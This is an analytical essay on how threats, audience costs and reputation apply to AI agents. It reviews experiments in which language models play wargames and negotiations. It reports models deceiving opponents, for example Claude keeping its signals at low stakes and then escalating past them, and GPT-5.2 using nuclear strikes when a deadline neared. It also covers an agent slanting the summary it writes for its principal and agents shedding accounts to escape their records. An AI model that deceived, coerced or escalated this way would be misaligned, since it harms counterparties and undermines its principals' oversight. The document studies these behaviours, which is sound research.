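Some AI agents would hardly need an audience to make their threats believable. *Cheap Threats* argues that cheap wars make threats less believable, but Sechser responds that a target has little reason to doubt a state will use force when force is cheap. The two views concern different costs, that of sending a threat and that of carrying it out. Bob learns nothing about his rival's intentions from a message that costs nothing to send. But if following through would cost the rival 0.1 units instead of 2, any penalty above 0.1 for backing down would be enough to make it follow through. Filing a negative report on another agent may cost that little, while a $100 advertising campaign does not.

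When an agent would lose a lot by carrying out its threat, an audience can make the threat believable only if the audience would see the agent back down, object, and be able to punish it. The punishment must also be one that influences what the agent does.

Principals have the most direct power over an agent, because they can rewrite its instructions, replace it or switch it off. But they often delegate work so that they don't have to read every message, and the agent may write the only summary they see. The agent could present its retreat as a sensible response to events, as a president might by pointing to new information.

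The principal would also have little reason to object if its agent backed down. Once Bob has refused, dropping the threat saves the principal the 2 units it would lose if the agent carried it out. This puts the principal in much the same position as the Americans who opposed a tariff threat and welcomed the retreat. Patell and Guest similarly suggest that American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. A principal might be angrier that the agent had made a threat in its name than that the agent had backed down.

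A calculating rival could still decide beforehand to treat every threat its agent abandons as a failed task. This would help the rival only if Bob's agent knew about the rule. If the rule were secret, Bob's agent would refuse as readily as before, the rival's agent would now carry out its threat, and both principals would lose.

Other agents could punish an agent that backs down by ignoring its next threat or declining to deal with it. To do so, they would have to see the exchange and recognise the agent later, which is difficult if it can return under a new name. Their motives also differ from those of voters. A voter may resent a leader who embarrasses the country, but a rival shop owner's agent would benefit from learning that the other agent backs down. It would have reason to use the retreat to predict that agent's behaviour, but not to punish it.

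The operator of a marketplace or messaging service is better placed than either because it can log every message, suspend accounts and hold deposits. But it is more likely to object to the threat than to the retreat. A charge of 3 units for making a threat would be a sunk cost, and the rival would still back down after a refusal. If the operator instead charged 3 units for running the advertisements, the loss from execution would rise from 2 to 5, and an audience cost would have to exceed 5 to make the threat worth executing.

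An operator could also create audience costs by accident. Suppose it offers to hold deposits to guarantee agents' commitments, and its software does not distinguish promises from threats. Bob's rival could then deposit 3 units that it would forfeit if Bob refused and it did not run the advertisements. The deposit would turn a bluff into a credible threat, even though the service was designed to help agents trust each other. To prevent this, the operator would have to check what each deposit guarantees and refuse those that reward harm.

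Courts can impose the heaviest penalties, but they hear only the disputes that someone brings to them, usually long after the event. They would seldom punish a retreat. Many legal systems treat some threats as crimes, and courts generally will not enforce an agreement to do something unlawful, so the law more often discourages making a threat or carrying it out. Lawful threats are an exception. If the rival signs a contract with an advertising agency that includes a 3-unit cancellation fee, a court would probably enforce the fee, so the rival would have tied its hands with an ordinary commercial contract.

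These penalties would matter only if they influenced the agent's choices. Presidents usually want to stay in office, but an agent has no comparable stake unless its training or instructions supply one. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last might give no weight to a suspension that begins after the task ends. A fine on its principal would probably work better, because many commercial agents have instructions to protect their principal's money. Developers could also score abandoned threats as failures during training, which might make an agent follow through even when nobody was watching. Training that discourages harm would instead make an agent more likely to back down, whatever the penalty.

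Bob's agent would have to work out which of these influences was strongest in the rival's agent. It may well understand audience costs in theory better than the dictators whom Snyder and Borghard had in mind, since language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing on the subject. But unless it can inspect the rival agent's code or instructions, it will not know what that agent loses by retreating. The rival's agent could announce that its principal will punish it for backing down, but a bluffing agent could just as easily announce the same thing.

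## Reputation and whether past conduct makes threats believed

Other shop owners may not want to punish Bob's rival for backing down from a threat, but they can still learn from it. A party's reputation is what others infer about its future conduct from its past conduct. Backing down can harm a party's reputation even if nobody disapproves, and later targets will then be more likely to refuse its demands. Political scientists have long argued about whether governments judge each other this way. With AI agents, it is also unclear whose past conduct counts, because one model can run as thousands of copies for different principals.

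### What a reputation can be about

A reputation is an observer's belief that a party has a particular trait. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth point out in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that one party can have several reputations at once, because observers know different things and weigh them differently. Three traits matter most for threats.

| Reputation for | Conduct that builds it | What a target infers |
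|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Standing firm despite heavy losses | This party will suffer a good deal before it gives way |
| Honesty | Not bluffing | This party means what it says |
| Restraint | Making no new demands on targets that complied | Giving in will end the matter |

A party can have one kind of reputation without the others. Cebul and colleagues note that a state may be known for bluffing and still have kept every agreement it signed. They also describe how Otto von Bismarck practiced restraint after defeating Austria and France. He took no Austrian territory and tied Germany to a series of treaties, which helped delay an alliance between France and Russia.

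Observers must also decide what past conduct shows. If Britain gives up a colony without a fight, other governments may conclude that its prime minister is timid, that Britain rarely fights for colonies, or that this colony was not worth a war. The first conclusion gives the leader a reputation, the second gives the country one, and the third gives neither one.

### Why carrying out one threat can pay

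Suppose the rival plans to threaten five shop owners in turn, starting with Bob, and each owner hears what happened to the earlier ones. The rival still gains 5 if an owner complies, loses 2 if it runs the advertisements, and gets nothing if it backs down.

If Bob refuses and the rival backs down, the other four owners refuse too and the rival gains nothing. If the rival runs the advertisements and the other four then leave, it loses 2 once and gains 5 four times, for a total of 18. A rival that follows through after every refusal still gains on average if each of the four has more than a 36% chance of leaving.

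This reasoning has a problem if everyone knows that the fifth owner is the last. The rival would then back down if the fifth owner refused, because there would be no later owner to intimidate, so the fifth owner refuses whatever happened before. The rival therefore has no reason to follow through against the fourth owner either, and the same argument applies to each earlier owner, back to Bob. Game theorists call this the chain store paradox.

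Reputation can still matter if nobody knows when the encounters will end, or if targets are unsure what kind of threatener they face. Renshon and colleagues use a standard model in which a few states would always rather resist a challenge than back down, and others gain by imitating them. The same logic applies to threateners. Suppose 20% of rivals always carry out their threats, whatever the loss, and owners can't tell which ones. An owner gives in only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to carry out the threat, so it would refuse a rival that had no other owners to threaten.

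With five owners, an ordinary rival has a reason to carry out its early threats so that later owners will think it is determined. We can work backward from the fifth owner, who should give in if the chance of facing a determined rival is at least 50%. That threshold halves for each earlier owner, to 25% for the fourth, 12.5% for the third and about 3% for Bob, who is first. If the chance is 20%, Bob and the next two owners give in and the fourth refuses. By then the rival has collected 15 without running any advertisements. Historians may therefore find few executed threats to count when a threatener's reputation is strong.

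Targets can also build a reputation by refusing to comply. If both sides are thinking of later encounters, neither wants to yield, and the threatener carries out the threat to show its resolve to future opponents.

The political scientist Anne Sartori emphasised honesty instead, arguing that diplomacy works because governments want others to believe them next time. If a state is caught bluffing, others may ignore its next warning, perhaps over something it would fight for, so it has a reason to be frank about what it won't fight for. Backing down hurts a state's reputation for honesty only if it had made a threat, whereas any retreat may hurt its reputation for resolve. If the rival asks Bob to leave, makes no threat and accepts his refusal, it may look weak but not dishonest.

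Backing down after a bluff can also damage a rival's reputation for honesty, a loss that the basic threat game leaves out. If a bluff works 30% of the time, it gains the rival 1.5 on average before counting that loss, so bluffing stops being worthwhile if each failed bluff loses the rival more than about 2.1 in later dealings.

### Whether governments judge each other by past conduct

Leaders act as if reputation matters. In 1975 the Ford administration responded forcefully when Cambodia seized the American ship Mayaguez, partly to show resolve after the defeat in Vietnam. But in their study of crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found much evidence that leaders expect others to judge them by past crises and little evidence that others do.

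Jonathan Mercer (1996) argued that people attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. By this reasoning, an adversary that stands firm can gain a reputation for resolve, but one that retreats does not gain a reputation for weakness, because observers attribute the retreat to its situation. Daryl Press (2005) studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American officials in the Cold War assessed their opponents. He found that they considered present power and interests, and found no evidence that they based their predictions on earlier retreats.

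Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that estimates of an opponent's interests may come from its past conduct. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain had negotiated over colonial issues ever since Suez and would not fight. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials spoke only of how little Britain valued the islands, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would find no direct sign that reputation had mattered.

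They therefore studied which states face new challenges. Their data cover 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and they assumed that this reputation faded to nothing over ten years. They controlled for military capabilities, distance, alliances and political systems.

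| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| Same, allowing for how many disputes the state had recently been in | More than twice as high |
| Same, leaving out the state it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
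| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

The 60% figure is the best evidence that onlookers learn from a retreat. The fifteenfold increase may be partly due to the same neighbour returning for more land. A hidden weakness could also make a state both yield and attract challengers, although the link between yielding and later challenges remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for lasting differences between pairs of states.

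These results show that a target that gives in attracts more challenges, which supports the fear behind Goliath's curse. They don't show that a state which carries out its threats has more success with the next one. Most militarized disputes contain no explicit demand. Earlier studies of deterrence by Paul Huth and others suggest that toughness can backfire. States that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in the next against the same opponent, but states that had bullied often did worse too. This may be because bullying ruins a state's reputation for restraint, even if it strengthens its reputation for resolve.

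The two sides are closer than they once were. On War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed to other evidence that reputation matters, such as the tendency of governments that make concessions to separatist rebels to face more such rebels. A critic replying there accepted that a state's record probably has some influence, but rejected the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's own results partly support the critic, because yielding over other issues had no clear effect on challenges over territory. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of recent books, also describes progress towards agreement that reputation matters, and discusses when it does.

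### Leaders and countries

Renshon and colleagues ran two survey experiments to test whether reputations belong to leaders or to countries. The first, in August 2014, asked 1,804 Americans about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. The second described in detail a confrontation between the United States and Iran. The researchers randomly varied whether A or Iran had stood firm in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in power then, and how much control that leader had over foreign policy.

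| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of standing firm, after backing down before | 35% | 32% |
| Expected chance of standing firm, after standing firm before | 80% | 66% |
| Extra effect of past conduct under the same leader, if the leader has little influence | 16 points | 5 points |
| Extra effect of past conduct under the same leader, if the leader has great influence | 24 points | 11 points |

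Much of the reputation belonged to the country, since past conduct still mattered a great deal after a change of leader. The leader's share was larger when the leader had more influence. Renshon and colleagues conclude that a reputation attaches most to whoever has most influence over the decision. They add that if a country's leaders tend to be alike, perhaps because they went through the same schools, observers should judge the country more than the individual.

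In the first experiment, past conduct had the same effect whether A was stronger or weaker than B. This counts against the idea that people consider present power and ignore the past. But the respondents were online workers who knew exactly what each country had done, and officials in a real crisis have much more to think about. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people draw inferences from past conduct than of how large the effect is in practice.

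Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can shape an international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. Similarly, Bob might learn something about whether to believe an agent's threats from how it handled a routine refund dispute.

### Who carries an AI agent's reputation

The findings on leaders suggest that a reputation for carrying out threats should attach to whoever decides whether to carry them out. If a rival has told its agent to follow through every time, the reputation should attach to the rival, who could give any other agent the same instruction. If the instructions leave the choice open, the choice depends on habits the model acquired in the developer's training. Other copies of the model share those habits, so their conduct is informative even if they work for strangers. A single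 copy needs its own reputation only if something sets it apart, such as a memory of earlier disputes.

Sharing a reputation changes who gains when an agent carries out a threat. If one copy runs the advertisements against Bob, its principal loses 2, but the benefit to the model's reputation may go to other principals whose agents run on the same model. Each principal would prefer that someone else take the loss. Only a party with a stake in all the copies, such as the developer, would take the whole benefit into account.

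Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse a party of this kind mathematically. In their model, a few AI providers each advise many clients and try to maximise their clients' total payoff. Nobody can see which provider advised the other side. They prove that long-run incentives can still sustain any feasible outcome that gives each provider more than it could guarantee itself alone. These outcomes include cooperation, but can also include lopsided arrangements in which one provider's clients regularly give in to another's. The proof assumes that clients follow the advice and that providers aim for the highest total, whereas developers today mostly optimise their models to help each user separately.

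A model's reputation is useful only if the model behaves consistently. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five agents playing ten rounds of a game. In each round the agents planned privately, announced a move publicly and then chose what to do. The same model kept its word in some games but almost never did in others.

| Model | Lowest rate of breaking announcements | Highest rate |
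|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Newer models have replaced these three, so the exact rates may be out of date. But if such swings are typical, an agent's record in one kind of dispute does little to predict its conduct in another, just as a state's retreat over trade does little to predict whether it will retreat over territory. Breaking an announcement isn't always harmful. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

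When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Bob's agent could likewise interpret a threat differently from how the rival's agent meant it.

### Updates and discarded identities

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no sign that a country's reputation resets when its leader changes, but a model update can replace the whole decision-maker. If a rival agent followed through on threats because of a standing instruction, an update should change little. If it did so because of the model's habits, the old record describes a different model. That record may still be a rough guide, because a developer is likely to train successive models in similar ways. The relevance of a past incident probably depends more on the number of updates since then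 than on the number of years.

An update may also lead to new threats. Atkinson and colleagues found that states with new leaders make more threats, and they argue that a change of leader makes a rival's resolve uncertain again. The principal of a newly updated agent could have the same reason to look determined. If the developer doesn't announce the update, nobody will know that resolve needs to be proved again, and targets will keep relying on the old record.

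An agent may also be able to escape its record by opening a new account. In the bluffing example, a failed bluff had to lower the rival's payoff by more than about 2.1 to deter the rival from bluffing. If opening a new account lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1 and targets treat strangers no worse than anyone else, a failed bluff lowers it by at most 0.1. Targets could respond by disbelieving all newcomers, but sincere newcomers would then have to carry out some threats before anyone believed them.

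The surviving records would also be misleading, because the rival would discard accounts with a history of bluffs and keep those with a history of executed threats. Long-lived accounts would therefore make the agents using them look more resolute than they are. Bob can shed a bad record less easily. He can replace his agent, but his shop stays at the same address, and a record of giving in stays with it. Disposable accounts also make assurances less believable, because a rival that has promised to leave Bob alone could return under another name.

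### What agents do with each other's records

Agents' logs could be far more complete than diplomatic archives, but the operator may not share them, and the targets that most need the information may never see it. The operator of a marketplace may not know how its sellers behaved either. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes platforms that receive only noisy and biased complaints about their AI sellers, and warns that a language model may not respond to a penalty as a rational seller would. Even an accurate log can mislead if an agent keeps its word only until it has enough trust to exploit, as some models have done in simulated crises.

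A longer record is not always more useful. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. Results were scored from 0% if nobody cooperated to 100% if everybody did.

| What agents could see | Average score |
|---|---|
| No record, single encounter | 7% |
| New partners, with each partner's recent moves | 32% |
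| New partners, with the moves of the partner's earlier partners as well | 23% |
| The same partner throughout, with recent moves | 59% |

Agents used the records to punish defection, refusing to cooperate 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A blank record was therefore no handicap, which is a problem for any system that relies on agents valuing their reputations. Since records were blank only in the first round, the difference may have more to do with timing. In one of the games, agents also cooperated more when the records showed fewer past rounds.

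Agents' past conduct has affected how readily others make concessions to them. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate 20 times while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each negotiation, the agents rated their trust in one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next. By the fifth negotiation, 82.5% to 100% of the honest agents' assessments ranked the saboteur least trustworthy. When an offer was better for an agent than no deal, the agent accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often from trusted proposers than from distrusted ones.

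Yet the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. In one setting, agents running Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations without scores and in 35.5% to 45% with them. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores, the rate rose to 58% to 68.5%. Random scores with the same instructions produced no significant gain, so the agents needed both accurate scores and instructions. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but benefited less.

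Neither experiment measured threats, so neither shows whether an agent known for following through wins more concessions. A direct test would give target agents randomly chosen logs of executed and abandoned threats and compare how often they comply. The negotiation results suggest that the answer would depend partly on the principal's instructions. Bob's agent might infer from the log that the rival usually bluffs and still agree to leave, unless Bob had told it how to use that information.

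## Escalation between language models in simulated crises

When Bob's rival threatens to run negative advertising, Bob's agent could reply by threatening to report the rival to the marketplace, or by advertising against the rival first. Either reply would be escalation, which means making a conflict more intense or broader. Either party can escalate, even before anyone has carried out a threat, whereas only the threatener can carry out a threat. The threat game leaves out escalation because its target can only give in or refuse.

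CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists four choices for a state in a conflict. It can escalate, carry on as before, reduce the intensity without abandoning its objectives, or cede the issue in dispute. Only ceding the issue is compliance. If both shops are running negative advertisements and Bob's agent halves its spending, it has de-escalated, but Bob is still in the market and the rival hasn't got what it demanded.

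### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models act for invented nations in a simulated wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers.

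The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

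### How Payne's tournament worked

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran two-player games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. A threat could therefore influence only later turns, after the opponent had also seen the action that came with it.

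The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. The models read a description of each option but did not see its number.

| Number | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, tests and threats |
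| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that acted at the higher level gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three options. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

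### How opponents responded

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened an all-out strike in 76%. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats. For actions at level 450 or above, where actual nuclear use begins, Payne gives a rate of 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. In his own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne applies the 25% to tactical nuclear use instead. These de-escalation rates are all low, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

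No model ever chose any of the eight options labelled as concessions. The mildest action the models took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of all choices). Payne treats this as reduced aggression and concludes that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. But if a threatener had demanded a return to the pre-crisis lines, a target that chose this option would have complied.

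The appendix also reports 285 conditional threats, explicit statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and followed them up more closely. Opponents still de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. The models wrote that they trusted GPT-5.2's threats less, so a reputation for bluffing seems to have affected what opponents believed more than what they did next. But with so few threats from Claude, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

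### Signals and actions

The models often did not do what they had announced. In the table, an action matches its signal if the two are within 50 points of each other on the ladder.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

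An action that falls short of its signal may be a failed bluff or a change of mind. Going further than the signal is a different kind of deception. It undermines coercion because a target can't give in to avoid harm that nobody has threatened.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time below level 200. They went further than its signals 70% of the time between levels 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this. For example, Claude wrote that a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation" by an opponent who expected restraint.

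The calculation probably exaggerates the pattern. Conventional options are at most 10 points apart, while most neighbouring nuclear options are 75 to 150 apart. If the same 50-point margin applies at every level, a model that acts one step away from its signal will usually count as honest at the bottom of the ladder and dishonest near the top. The breakdown also sorts turns by the action taken, and an unusually high action is likely to be above its signal even if a model departs from its signals at random.

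### Credibility and speed of escalation

When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible. They reached the nuclear part of the escalation ladder by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Payne concludes that high mutual credibility can accelerate a conflict instead of preventing it.

GPT-5.2 also had high credibility with itself, but its game against itself ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, the lowest nuclear option. Gemini had low credibility with itself, and its game reached the nuclear part of the ladder in the first turn and ended in nine. Each pairing played only once, and the scenarios differed: Claude's was about a rising power challenging a declining one, while GPT-5.2's was about keeping allies. Three games like these can't show how credibility affects escalation in general. They are compatible with a simpler idea, that escalation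 depends on what each side believes the other is willing to do. A side can wait if it is sure the other will show restraint, but it has a reason to move first if it is sure the other will attack.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, both sides were told in the scenario that the contest would end after 12 to 20 turns. With these deadlines, the win rates almost reversed, as the table shows for games between different models.

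| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is much harder to attribute to chance. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself) and in all eight games with a deadline.

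In one game, the side holding more territory at the end of turn 15 would win a set of mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In another game, GPT-5.2 launched a series of nuclear strikes on a turn when Gemini had predicted it would stay below the nuclear threshold.

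This resembles the last encounter in the chain store paradox, where nobody has to think about what comes afterwards. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The mining game is some evidence that the deadline had an effect, since nobody's survival was at stake in it, though its winner-takes-all rule may have mattered too. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not how long a model could reason.

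### Why these figures are not success rates

The 25% is not directly comparable to the 41% of threats between states that ended in full compliance, because the two figures measure different things.

The 25% figure is the share of nuclear-level actions after which the opponent did something less severe. Many of these nuclear-level actions came with no particular demand, so an opponent that moved from a nuclear strike to a conventional offensive had de-escalated without complying with any demand. Sechser also excluded threats between states already at war, whereas both sides in these games were often fighting when they threatened each other. The 268 actions came from only 21 games, so one opponent that rarely backed down could account for many failures.

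The 27% for conditional threats is a closer match, but it can count successful threats as failures, because many of the threats were deterrent. Claude, for instance, warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. If Gemini had then continued its conventional attacks without a nuclear launch, the threat would have worked but still been counted as a failure, because Gemini had not de-escalated.

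Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after turns without a threat. Threats made matters worse if that rate was 40%, but helped a lot if it was 10%. The tournament therefore cannot support the claim that threats between language models provoke more escalation than they prevent.

Payne argues that nuclear weapons served as tools of compellence rather than deterrence, because they gained territory without making opponents back down. In Schelling's terms, gaining territory this way is closer to brute force, because the scoring rule transferred it whatever the opponent decided.

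### What the game rewarded

Carrying out a threat is wasteful in the threat game, but the scoring in Payne's game included no comparable loss. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, so no settlement could have left both models better off than fighting. Combat wore down their forces, but territory decided the winner, and the surest way to gain it was to choose a higher level of escalation than the opponent. A model that made a concession usually lost territory and got nothing in return.

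Another rule gave the models a reason to use nuclear weapons, not just threaten to use them. A threat of an all-out strike counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw the results of every turn and could learn from them.

The instructions also encouraged aggression. One leader was described as cautious but worried about looking weak, and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. The scenario about allies included a warning that backing down would lead other countries to defect. Models that treated concessions as disastrous may simply have taken that view from the scenario. Each model played both leaders, so the personalities cannot explain the differences between the models, but they may have made all three more aggressive.

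The accidents distort the results too. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only make an action more severe, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option. Each model's action totals still include its accidents. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model acted at or above the level of tactical nuclear use in at most 11% of its choices. The 95% figure is so much higher because it counts every game in which either side took at least one such action.

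Accidents happened on 46 turns, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. They could hardly have known otherwise without being told, and a claim that an escalation was accidental would have been easy to fake. Software agents also make errors, so Bob's agent might need a way to show that a hostile message was a malfunction, such as a log that the marketplace operator can check.

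### Whether the escalation comes from the model or the game

Researchers have proposed different explanations for the escalation in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the texts that language models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on accepting defeat or ending a war, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

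In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of the goals that the games set. They placed two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute in a crisis and let the AI players set their own agendas. The players tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. They avoided it again when one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons against each other only when League and Dawson told the state with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and the players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu.

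Two larger studies from August 2026 both tested GPT-5.2, in very different settings. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the final move in a board game where only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won immediately. Touchent used a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The scenarios had no winner, and the models could recommend not escalating.

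| Test | Setting | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | No deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Launching wins at once, with no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single recommendation, no winner | Under 2% of answers on escalation |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. But a fixed disposition to escalate would not easily produce such a range. The results fit League and Dawson's explanation better, although the studies differed in many other ways.

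The model still matters. When launching was unnecessary because the nuclear power was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Touchent also found that the language of reasoning made a difference. In this scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, but in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. This gives some support to Panda and Reddie, since Japanese texts about nuclear weapons probably have a different emphasis. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language.

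Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers on escalation, depending on the model, and recommended nuclear use far less often. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. When the researchers asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation, so a single game between two models can be a poor guide to the next one.

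More realistic scenarios may also produce less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. But Keay gives no figures, and he told the model to weigh escalation against restraint, which may have made escalation less likely.

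*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that nobody should base plans or policy on wargames with language models without an auditable case that doing so is safe. It argues that these wargames should be used today to expose failures in AI agents. Payne's tournament is valuable for this purpose, because a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have had little warning of how it behaved when it was about to lose.

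For Bob, all this makes his rival's instructions to its agent at least as important as the model the agent runs on. An agent told to drive Bob out by the end of the month has an opponent to beat and a deadline, much like GPT-5.2 in the mining game. If its task is instead to increase profits, it has a reason to stop once the fight loses money. League and Dawson propose testing the effect of goals with a few hundred runs of one scenario on one model, varying only whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. The same experiment could measure coercion if it also randomly varied whether a player received a threat, stated exactly what the threatener demanded, and let both sides gain from a settlement.

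## How AI agents respond to threats in negotiations and shared tasks

The scheduling negotiation that Smith and colleagues built always offers a settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting, which Payne's wargames never did. Two AI assistants try to agree on a time for a one-hour meeting between two team leads in the same organisation, neither of whom has authority over the other. Each assistant sees only its own team lead's calendar, which has eight slots. The team lead has asked for one slot, some of the others are free, and the rest are taken by other commitments. In all 50 pairs of calendars, the slot each lead asked for clashes with a commitment of the other lead, and exactly one slot is free for both.

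Each assistant places a hold on a slot and can see the other's hold. The meeting goes ahead only if the holds match by the time the messages run out. Neither assistant knows how many messages it has.

In the coercion runs, the researchers told one assistant to apply coercive pressure and gave it two tools. One adds a review of the other team lead to their professional record, where management can see it. The other reports the opposing assistant for misconduct, which may lead to its suspension. The researchers also told the coercer not to give up its preferred slot, suggest another, argue about the merits of the times or invent facts.

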